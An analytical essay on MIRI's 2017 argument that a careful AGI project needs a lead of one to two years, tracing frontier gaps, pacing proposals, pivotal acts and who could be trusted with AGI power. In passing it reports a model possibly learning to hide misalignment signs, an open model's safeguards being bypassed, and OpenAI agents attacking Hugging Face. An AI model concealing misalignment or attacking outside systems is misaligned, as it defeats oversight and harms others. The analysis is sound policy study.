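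The analogy is not very convincing, because a wish not to manipulate people doesn't contradict any fact, whereas "2 + 2 = 5" contradicts everything else the AGI knows about arithmetic. MIRI's own orthogonality thesis implies that greater intelligence gives a machine no reason to drop a goal it really has. But training may produce only an imitation of the goal, and the makers can't correct that mistake if the AGI kills them first. So the safety work that every developer has to do may be the easier part, which would leave a careful project to do the harder part alone.

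### From a few months to many years

Even if safety work is extra, it may not take long. Anthropic has described an approach called "Bumpers", in which developers check a model for warning signs of misalignment and, if they find any, return to an earlier step and try again. Anthropic hopes that the signs will disappear after a fairly small number of attempts and that the resulting model will then very probably be aligned. If three attempts were enough and each took two months, the process would take six months. Anthropic says it isn't certain of either hope. The second matters more, because if a model learned to hide the warning signs, the process would end just as quickly but produce an unaligned model.

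AI could also speed up the safety work. If automated researchers cut a four-year project to four months, the 50% in Yudkowsky's proposition would shrink from two years to two months. But a careful project's rivals could use the same sort of AI to catch up, so a two-month lead would be about as hard to keep as a two-year lead had been. The people who have to approve the AGI's actions would also still think at their usual speed.

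Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) returns to the idea of a slowdown at the end, and finds that in many of the cases it considers, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or a few years. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up greatly once researchers have the actual AGI to study. In his model, very rapid progress lasts for weeks or months and fast progress for around another year, after which the easier problems run out. He also models a developer who tests the AGI repeatedly during the pause. This developer does best by not fixing a launch date in advance and waiting longer if the tests keep failing, which a project with a lead of exactly six months could not do.

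Bostrom assumed this burst of safety progress and did not measure it. His answer also depends on considering only people alive now, many of whom would die of old age during a long delay. If AI could raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, then launching it at once would increase their expected lifespan even with a 97% chance that it killed everyone, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. The mathematician Olle Häggström has strongly criticised the paper for leaving out future generations. Anyone who also cares about them will want a much lower risk before launch, and so probably a longer pause.

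In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) matches plans to the time available for safety work. Greenblatt imagines that strong international cooperation could provide about ten years. The US government acting alone might secure one to three years, close to what Yudkowsky wanted in 2017. A leading company with no such help might have two to nine months, and would have to use them to hand the work over to AI systems quickly, perhaps in a "janky" way.

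The opposite objection to the two-year figure comes from within MIRI, where Yudkowsky thought by 2021 that two years would almost certainly not be enough. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue for a global ban with no end date. This doesn't contradict the February 2017 proposition, which set only a minimum. But on this later view, a lead of one or two years could no longer be the main thing a careful project lacked.

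In the November memo, Yudkowsky had described a single global project with no serious competitors, which could take an extra ten years or more to make its AGI safe. He rated this "unrealistic" and warned people not to attempt it, because they would probably just create another dangerous competitor. Two years was less than he would have liked, but he chose it partly because he thought a project might get that much time.

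Others now want to give every developer more time. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If every developer observed such a delay, researchers could work on safety while it lasted, and no project would need a lead over the others.

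## Has any developer had such a lead since 2017?

### DeepMind and the single team

In his November 2017 memo, Yudkowsky called DeepMind the "obvious candidate" for the two-year lead that he graded "adequate". DeepMind had tools that outsiders could not use and many excellent researchers, but it would have had to keep more of its research secret and meet his other conditions. If it did, he guessed that "it might be possible to save the Earth". He thought OpenAI was further behind in several respects but had significantly better safety research.

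Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had hoped for something similar. In his biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), the journalist Sebastian Mallaby writes that Hassabis thought a "singleton", a single project without serious rivals, gave the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis sometimes talked of gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to build it, according to passages quoted in *Book review*, a LessWrong review of the biography. He also dreamed of an international body, like the physics laboratory CERN, that would oversee the final steps to AGI, according to The Wire's review, *No, the people who are building AI don't know*. These hopes included no fixed point at which DeepMind would slow down.

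Yudkowsky blamed Elon Musk for ending that hope. As he understood it, Hassabis was explicitly trying to get a large enough advantage before Musk "blew it up, started an openness fad and an arms race" by helping to found OpenAI in 2015. Mallaby describes Hassabis as personally angry that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, listened to its plans, and then used what they heard to start a competitor.

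OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind's lead as a danger in itself. According to Fortune (2023), Musk has said he wanted an open-source nonprofit to counterbalance Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. An early email that OpenAI later published said DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and called for "a high sense of urgency". Another message, released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, said a good future was very unlikely unless somebody slowed Hassabis down. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, claims Hassabis planned to be an "AGI dictator".

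Yudkowsky's charge is partly convincing. OpenAI did become DeepMind's main rival, and when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, other companies had much less reason to be cautious about releasing their own models. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted in *The Infinity Man*, that however much Hassabis might have wished to slow down, "he saw no choice but to rush forward".

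But DeepMind and its parent company gave away much of their advantage. In February 2025, Hassabis told Axios that Google had published almost all of its innovations, including AlphaGo and the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Around 2019, DeepMind also underestimated how much models would improve if developers made them larger, and it fell behind for a while. So even without OpenAI, DeepMind might have lost its lead to anyone who read Google's papers and tried larger models sooner. Mallaby is inclined to think a race was inevitable. His reviewer is not convinced, because countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed to limit nuclear weapons.

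### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's 2018 Charter addressed the problem of a narrow lead. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Until then OpenAI would compete, because it thought it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affected society, and that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

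A promise like this could lengthen a careful project's lead without any new discovery. If the project were three months ahead of OpenAI and a year ahead of everyone else, its lead would grow to a year when OpenAI dropped out, and OpenAI's staff could help with the safety work.

OpenAI has never announced that it was applying the clause, and nobody has reported that it did. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the promise as one way the company's structure encouraged good behaviour. Euronews (2026) reports that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include it. Earlier that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring, which is nearly the opposite of helping one careful project finish first.

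The clause was also weak in practice because OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI. It had to step aside only for a project that was clearly ahead, and in a close race every company can believe it will get there first. By 2026 the two-year trigger no longer sounded remote. Hassabis said in July that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". But OpenAI was one of the leaders, so it could easily have argued that the clause did not apply.

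### The gaps in late 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, which tied it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and brought Google closer to the top than at any time since February. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 by 11 November.

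Fable 5.2 was therefore 8 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. In May, Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models were on average 8 points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. At that rate, Google would have been about four months behind Anthropic, though the gap may be shorter because progress has sped up since May. OpenAI had been level with Anthropic weeks before.

MIRI also had reason to worry about developers further back, especially if they publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. Anyone with the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. In December, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) measured how far open models trailed closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a separate index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed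 model had scored at least as high. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337 points, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open models were further behind in hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, found the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, about level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

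| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, general ability | About 4 months at the pace of early 2026 |
| Best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best closed model and Amazon Ergo, general ability (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Best closed and best open model, hacking (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Lead Yudkowsky wanted in 2017 | Over 1 year, preferably 2 years |

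OpenAI may have had a longer lead, though only over open models. By the scores in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?*, no open model caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, about 16 months after OpenAI released it. But OpenAI was never that far ahead of its closest competitor. Anthropic had already built a product similar to ChatGPT, and OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release it.

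### What Anthropic did with five months

In April 2026, Anthropic had a clear lead in one dangerous ability, cyberattack, and it used the time for defence. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws in important software.

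The lead lasted about five months. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that GLM-5.3 could build such attacks too. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but a US government testing centre also assessed the model and called it the most capable open model for hacking. Epoch AI then had GLM-5.3 study published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each (listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

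This was a small version of what MIRI had in mind, with a developer using its lead to protect the world before others caught up. Defenders benefited, but that did not stop anyone from building a similar model, so the protection had to be good enough by the time the lead ran out. Although five months was long enough to find thousands of flaws, an attacker could still get in through any that remained unfixed.

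### A gap on a test and a lead in development

A benchmark gap measures how long ago the public could first use a model with the same score. MIRI cared about how long a rival would need to build an equally capable system, and the two can differ greatly.

Release dates can understate a developer's lead because companies can use a model privately before releasing it. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January but releases it in May, and a rival finishes an equal model in June and releases it at once. The public gap is one month, but the developer had a lead of five months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

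The gap also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because its score stayed the same as time passed. A new Kimi model could close much of the gap in a day.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Even for a single model, the estimated gap depends on the choice of tests. Raschka put Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024, 71 days behind. SemiAnalysis gave Llama 86 points and OpenAI's GPT-4o 95.5, and found that no open model matched GPT-4o until December 2024.

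A rival might advance more slowly than the leader did. Followers can learn from a released model, for example by training their own models on its answers (distillation). If the leader kept its best model secret, as MIRI wanted, followers would have to discover more for themselves. They may also have fewer chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the leader stops when a rival is 93 days behind, the rival catches up in 93 days if it advances as fast as the leader did, or in 186 days at half that speed.

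So a secretive developer could have a longer lead than the benchmarks show. Doubling Kimi's 93 days to account for the rival's slower progress, then adding four months for private use, would give about ten months, still less than the year Yudkowsky wanted. The correction would be smaller against the other leading American companies, which are closer behind than Moonshot and have far more chips. A secret lead of a year or more is still possible, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

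### Asking for time instead of winning it

In 2026, people at the leading companies began to argue that everyone should slow down together. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Hassabis had published his own framework two weeks before. He proposed an American standards body, funded by the industry and answerable to the government, modelled on the organisation that polices Wall Street brokers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, companies would at first volunteer their models for safety tests up to 30 days before release. Passing the tests could later become compulsory, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew. Testing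 before release does little about a model that a company uses privately to build the next one, so only the slowdown could provide time on the scale MIRI wanted, and Hassabis did not say how long it might last.

The pressure increased after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at maximum speed for much longer (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

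Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most specific proposals. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. This is close to the lead that Yudkowsky wanted in 2017. Amodei thought a delay would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He wanted outside evaluators at every leading company, then common limits on progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

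In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed that a company that trains a much stronger model should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build more capable ones. A government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to stop AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can check them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait of its own and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

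These waits are unlikely to add up to a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in an AI Futures Project model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new generation of AI. Six 60-day waits would add up to 360 days if all research stopped during each one, but researchers would carry on with the previous generation, which is only slightly weaker.

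Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project got similar results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week training delay would gain only two or three days because the rest of its research would continue. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Häggström was harsher about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), calling Anthropic's promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it".

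### Time from a lead and time from a rule

A developer with a lead can slow down without persuading its rivals that the danger is real or checking whether they are keeping a promise. But it has to get ahead first, and its rivals respond by going faster. Amodei denies that Anthropic is trying to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI, and says that it wants to set an example for competitors to copy. But he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices.

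Under a common rule, a company can spend three months on safety without letting its competitors get three months ahead. But this protects the company only from competitors the rule covers. If every American company stopped for six months and Moonshot continued at the leaders' former pace, Moonshot would catch up after about three months. American companies would then depend on a shared lead over China, much as MIRI's careful project depended on its own lead.

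Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while the democracies slow down, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that the rivalry rules out a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

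In a passage of Mallaby's book quoted in *williamkiely's Shortform*, Hassabis imagines a ten-year moratorium on AI during which chips keep improving. By the end, a talented programmer might have the computing power of a data centre at home, and there would be many more competitors than the few who know one another today. A long delay could therefore leave the world with less control than before, unless it also covered chips or researchers used the time to solve alignment.

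MIRI wanted a lead partly so that one project could end the acute risk period before others had a dangerous AGI. A waiting period also does not give any project that chance. Developers who wait together are likely to reach dangerous AI at about the same time, so several of them could cause a catastrophe once the wait ended. To prevent this, somebody would have to keep enforcing limits on all of them, or one of them would still have to pull ahead.

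## Who was to be trusted with this power, and should anyone have been?

A developer that stopped all its rivals, or enforced limits on them, would have enormous power over everyone else. MIRI therefore cared who the leading developer was as well as how far ahead it was. In his November 2017 memo, Yudkowsky gave six conditions for a project that people could trust to build the first AGI. For each, he described what he would consider token, improving and adequate efforts.

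| Condition | Token effort | Adequate effort |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody with real power opposes the very idea of aligning AGI or wants an AGI in every household | Everyone in command, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Staff can keep a discovery secret, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees to secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
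| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Major governments can't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders don't praise dictatorship, and they make vague promises to share the benefits | Leaders commit to something like CEV in the long run, and to moral humility until then |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that an AI won't automatically obey them | The project treats building an AGI as mostly a matter of aligning it, and has a technical leader who can invent new safety measures |
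| Resources | The project can attract donors and good researchers | The project can get things done two years before anyone else |

### What each condition prevents

Trustworthy command keeps the project's owners from undoing its safety work. Yudkowsky thought even well-meaning owners might do this. He agreed with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, that it would be wrong to mistreat a sentient being because it was made of silicon. But he thought Page expected AGI to be friendly automatically, and so might object to alignment as an attempt to keep AI "chained up". An owner with that belief could ruin a careful project by ordering its staff to remove the restraints. Yudkowsky wanted a board that would let the technical leaders prepare to erase the AGI if the board itself suddenly tried to release it to the public.

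Research closure and operational security both protect a project's code and ideas. Closure keeps the project's own researchers from publishing what they find, as they normally would, while operational security keeps out thieves. When a project makes only a token effort at closure, somebody always objects that secrecy is pointless because another group will publish a similar idea six months later. An adequate project would screen its staff as strictly as governments screen people who handle secrets, and would keep its AGI code in a guarded server room with no outside connection. Yudkowsky rated military-grade security even higher, but he thought trying to get it would probably backfire, because any organisation that could provide it would be hard to trust with an AGI.

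Even a project that keeps its AGI safe and secret could use it badly, so Yudkowsky asked for a commitment to the common good. He wanted leaders who cared about people alive now as well as the distant future, and who would not act on every idea that seemed good to them.

The alignment mindset prevents a project from honestly but wrongly believing that its AGI is safe. A project could hire a safety team, publish respectable papers and still make this mistake. In the fundraising post, MIRI listed "security mindset" and "heavy prioritization of alignment work" as separate conditions, bringing the total to seven. The distinction is useful because a project could put most of its staff on alignment without employing anyone who could spot a deep flaw.

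Finally, resources keep a careful project from being too slow to matter.

Yudkowsky warned that merging two projects lowers the better one to the level of the worse. If a project that screens its staff joins one that doesn't, the combined project has unscreened staff. This makes OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a careful rival look less generous, since hundreds of new colleagues would have been a security problem. The rival might have done better to accept OpenAI's offer to stop competing but decline its help.

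### The verdict in 2017

Yudkowsky wrote that a researcher who wanted to work for the common good could join "literally zero projects", and that no project was close to good enough. He thought DeepMind came closest on resources. OpenAI would earn only a token grade for resources, and only if it were adequate in the other five respects. It might not earn even that for command, because Elon Musk had apparently wanted to publish the code of superhuman AI and might be able to sway a majority of the board. Musk left the board in February 2018.

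Yudkowsky put both companies "in the basement" for alignment mindset. As far as he knew, even OpenAI's safety research, the better of the two, was useless for a serious AGI. Both companies also had a long way to go on the common good. He thought this was one of the easier conditions to meet, but that publishing a mission statement about moral humility would not meet it.

He wrote that if he had a lot of money and wanted to get a serious project out of OpenAI, he would probably take the researchers who could pass screening and start a separate organisation. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, but nobody had screened them by his standards.

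Yudkowsky called the alignment mindset "the real killer" because he knew of no instructions that would help a project acquire it. He compared the difficulty to a paradox named after the programmer and investor Paul Graham, in which a company with no taste can't hire a good designer because nobody there can tell which designers are good. Similarly, executives with only ordinary caution can't tell deep thinking about safety from confident talk. He concluded that getting the mindset into a project "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares". He would not completely rule out a project with Paul Christiano in technical command, and he hoped to find more suitable people among brilliant young computer security researchers.

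He also doubted that he could write his knowledge down and hand it to a good programmer, because some of the main ideas would turn out to be wrong, and somebody would have to notice before an accident and think of replacements. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), an interview by a grant-making foundation, he had already said that he never had much hope of approaching a random AGI project that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. The right project had to have worked with extreme care from the start, though it did not have to be in "MIRI's basement".

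The paradox makes Yudkowsky's sixfold test hard for anyone else to use. If only people with the mindset can recognise it, a government or a donor can't check whether Yudkowsky has it, and has to take his word. In computer security, outsiders can partly solve this problem by looking at how often attackers break into an expert's systems. An AGI project may not survive its first serious failure, so outsiders would have no such record.

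### One veto over everything afterwards

Yudkowsky set a high standard for the leaders' values because he expected their power to last long after the pivotal act. He reasoned as follows:

1. The first task-directed AGI would be much weaker than a true superintelligence, because its makers would have given up a lot of ability to keep it understandable. It could not defend anyone against a superintelligence, so its operators would have to make sure that nobody built one.
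2. The operators could not do this discreetly while leaving other AGI projects free to do as they liked. They would have to watch those projects very closely.
3. If somebody then wanted to use an AGI for another purpose, it would be simpler and safer to give the job to the original AGI than to let a second one run.
4. Every later use of superhuman science and engineering would therefore need the approval of whoever commanded the first AGI.

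Yudkowsky called this a "single effective veto point". He thought the world would also have one if other groups could run their own AGIs under close supervision, since somebody would still need the power to stop them.

The commanders could veto plans to upload human minds, raise human intelligence or build a better AGI to carry out CEV, and humanity might then permanently lose most of what it could have achieved. Yudkowsky imagined a universe in which 99.9% of thinking beings have no civil rights because people on Earth once decided that minds running on computers were not real people. He thought this could be much worse than an unaligned AGI killing everyone. He didn't think a popular vote would necessarily prevent it, because nearly everyone affected by the decision might have no vote.

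A veto can be hard to distinguish from a right to rule. If humanity has three plans for its long-term future and the commanders reject two, they have effectively chosen the third. This is hard to reconcile with the fundraising post, in which MIRI described the stable period as a time for humanity to make that choice. Readers in 2017 saw "a commitment to the common good" in a list of requirements, but no mention of a veto.

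### Should a few people decide for everyone?

People often asked Soares whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over the future. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he answered that he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since none existed, the job would fall to whoever was in a position to prevent the catastrophe. He agreed that this group must not decide how the future goes. It should end the danger and then hand the larger questions to a process that lets morality keep improving. To illustrate why that matters, he asked readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their morals in place 2,000 years ago.

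Soares was fairly optimistic about this handover because, with the danger gone, people could take their time over it, and alignment researchers had already thought a lot about how to do it. He also argued that anyone who solved alignment would have shown unusual competence and sanity, and so would be more likely than most to give up their power responsibly.

Soares's argument about competence is not very reassuring, because the people who solve a technical problem may not be the ones who control the result. Manhattan Project scientists built the atomic bomb, but the president and the military decided how to use it. In June 1945 a group of them in Chicago urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first, but the government bombed two cities without doing so. An AGI project's researchers could be as humble as Soares hoped and still lose control to their employer or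 their government.

One commenter objected that no handover could be neutral, because people's values can develop in many different ways and whoever picks one influences the result. A defender of Soares replied that human beings are similar enough to agree eventually on important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, and that the universe has enough resources for them to live in different ways where they still disagree. The commenter did not oppose helping everyone and thought people could accept having to choose a procedure, but wanted researchers to stop describing the choice as neutral. That seems right, because a careful group could influence the result far less than a selfish one but could not promise to have no influence at all.

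### The harm done by planning it

Critch argued in *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022) that a plan to shut down every other AGI project does harm long before anyone can carry it out. The project has to hire people willing to break into competitors' computers or send tiny robots to destroy their hardware. Other institutions will not want to work with such people. As the team grows, its members will start to suspect one another, because any newcomer with doubts might betray the plan. If the team gets a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before somebody can stop it.

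Rivals will hear about the plan from people who leave the project. They will fear for their property and even their physical safety, which gives them a reason to take more risks to reach AGI first. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that the head of the project should worry too, because employees who are willing to attack other companies for the greater good might one day leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against their own company.

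Critch also attacked the reasoning behind the plan. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody would eventually build an unsafe one if the world allowed it, but he did not think it followed that the first developer had to stop everyone else by force. He thought a company would probably produce other startling systems before it had AGI. It could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed such things were possible, and who could then help bring in regulation. Critch even supported developing ways to destroy a runaway AI's hardware in an emergency, but he did not want AI companies to plan it.

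In the replies to *Pivotal Act Intentions*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth doubted that evidence would move governments this way. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments had not stopped it even after COVID-19 showed how much damage a virus can do. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act by itself and ignoring the fear and panic that a project would cause while working toward it.

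Critch's alternative was an "AI immune system". The whole internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Different countries and companies would build different parts of the network. Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused to take part. He suspected the plan relied on a global dictatorship that Critch had not described.

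These are fair questions, since somebody has to use force against those who refuse. But it matters how many people control it. If five governments each run part of the network, none of them can easily turn it against the other four. The drawback is that any one of them may be able to delay a shutdown when the world has only hours to act.

Critch was making predictions and had no example of a project that had tried a pivotal act. The founding of OpenAI is some evidence for his claim about fear, since its founders were afraid of Hassabis even though he had not threatened to destroy anyone's computers.

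### How long can flawed people hold such power?

When Yudkowsky's memo came out in 2022, a reader named Mitchell Porter told Bensinger that MIRI's real aim seemed to be an AI that could take over the world without killing anyone, in the hope that its operators would later work out what to do with it. Porter did not believe that a handful of people could hold such power safely for long, even if they were the UN Security Council. He thought they would be tempted to use the AGI for other purposes and would become a kind of world government. He wanted researchers to finish and publish the theory of CEV before anyone built AGI, so that whoever built it first would know what to do with it.

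Bensinger replied that "taking over the world" brings to mind conquerors who fight over scarce resources and gain at other people's expense. In this case, he said, everyone would die if nobody acted, and afterwards there would be far more than enough for everyone. He admitted that the plan carried "serious risks and moral hazards". But he thought Porter's plan also took control of the world, and left less time to decide what to do with it. An AGI that carried out CEV would immediately start to shape the whole future. A limited AGI would let people wait, and they could still move on to CEV quickly if it turned out to be easy. He did not see why an extra three years of human control should be more dangerous than running a version of CEV that nobody had been able to test.

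Whether anyone should be trusted with this power depends a lot on how long they hold it. Suppose command of the AGI has a 1% chance each year of passing to somebody who will abuse it. The chance of this happening is about 3% over three years, but almost 40% over 50. Nobody knows the real figure, but people retire, die and lose political fights, so the founders' good intentions protect the project less as time goes on. Bensinger thought a few calendar years might be enough if uploaded people did the thinking. His reply to Porter is good if the stable period is that short, but much weaker if it lasts several decades. Porter's plan avoids the long wait only if researchers finish the theory in time, and Bensinger thought they almost certainly would not.

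### Did the idea of a good project feed the race?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, had argued against MIRI's plans since 2004. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he wrote that its plan of around 2013, in which MIRI or a similar group would build a Sovereign, would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. He said in the comments that most of his objections also applied to a task-directed AGI, though the 2017 strategy was not his main subject.

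One objection was that a small team could never be confident it had found every safety problem. Only a reckless team would therefore switch its AGI on, so the plan would be pointless for a cautious one. Dai compared this with cryptography, where some systems with published security proofs turned out years later to be insecure because a proof had relied on a false assumption, even though the whole field had good reasons to look for mistakes. An AGI team would have a much harder problem and far fewer people checking its work.

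Two of Yudkowsky's conditions conflict here. Research closure keeps out critics as well as people who would steal the research, but the alignment mindset requires somebody to find the project's mistakes. A project could swear outside reviewers to secrecy, as governments do for secret weapons, but it would still choose the reviewers itself.

A participant in the discussion replied that experts can build fairly secure systems if they take enough care, and that a team without a real solution should not build the AGI. He would want the plan to go ahead if the team had a solution that had survived thorough checking and a "sane and moral process" for governing its use. Dai asked what such a process could be, given that the plan required speed and secrecy. He thought most people would refuse to trust a small group with this power if they knew about it.

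Dai also claimed that MIRI's plan had predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race and made it harder for advocates of a pause to get attention. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, learned about the idea of AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

Another commenter thought Dai was confusing Yudkowsky's attempt to build a safe AI with his efforts to tell everyone how important AI would be. The talk and the introduction were part of the publicity. The commenter guessed that Hassabis had never expected MIRI to build a powerful AI, and so was not racing to beat it. This is persuasive about DeepMind, whose methods were very different from MIRI's. OpenAI's founders did fear a single winner, but they feared it would be DeepMind, not MIRI. Hassabis's own hope for a single project resembles MIRI's, but that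 alone doesn't show he got the idea from MIRI.

Yudkowsky warned of part of this danger in the 2017 memo. He wrote that anyone who persuaded another rich person, company or government to start an AGI project would almost certainly create one without the alignment mindset, and so add a competitor to the race. But any founder can read a description of the project that ought to win and decide that it fits their own company. Yudkowsky and Soares now answer such founders in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website of their 2025 book. They write that it doesn't matter whether the "good guys" or the "bad guys" build superintelligence, because nobody knows how to control what it will want.

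### Two tests of command

Two leading developers have tried to put AGI under the control of people who would not follow only commercial interests, but both attempts failed, for different reasons.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up a board to oversee the ethics and safety of DeepMind's work. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, because they believed no single company should control such powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab.

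Yudkowsky would have graded a project's command as "improving" if a legal contract gave control of its technology to a group that understood alignment, instead of to the company's board. DeepMind wanted something similar but could not get it. It needed Google's money and computers to stay ahead, so it was in a poor position to demand independence. A project may therefore have to give up trustworthy command to get the resources it needs, but Yudkowsky's standard requires both.

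OpenAI had the independence that DeepMind wanted, at least on paper. The board of a nonprofit controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave OpenAI, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

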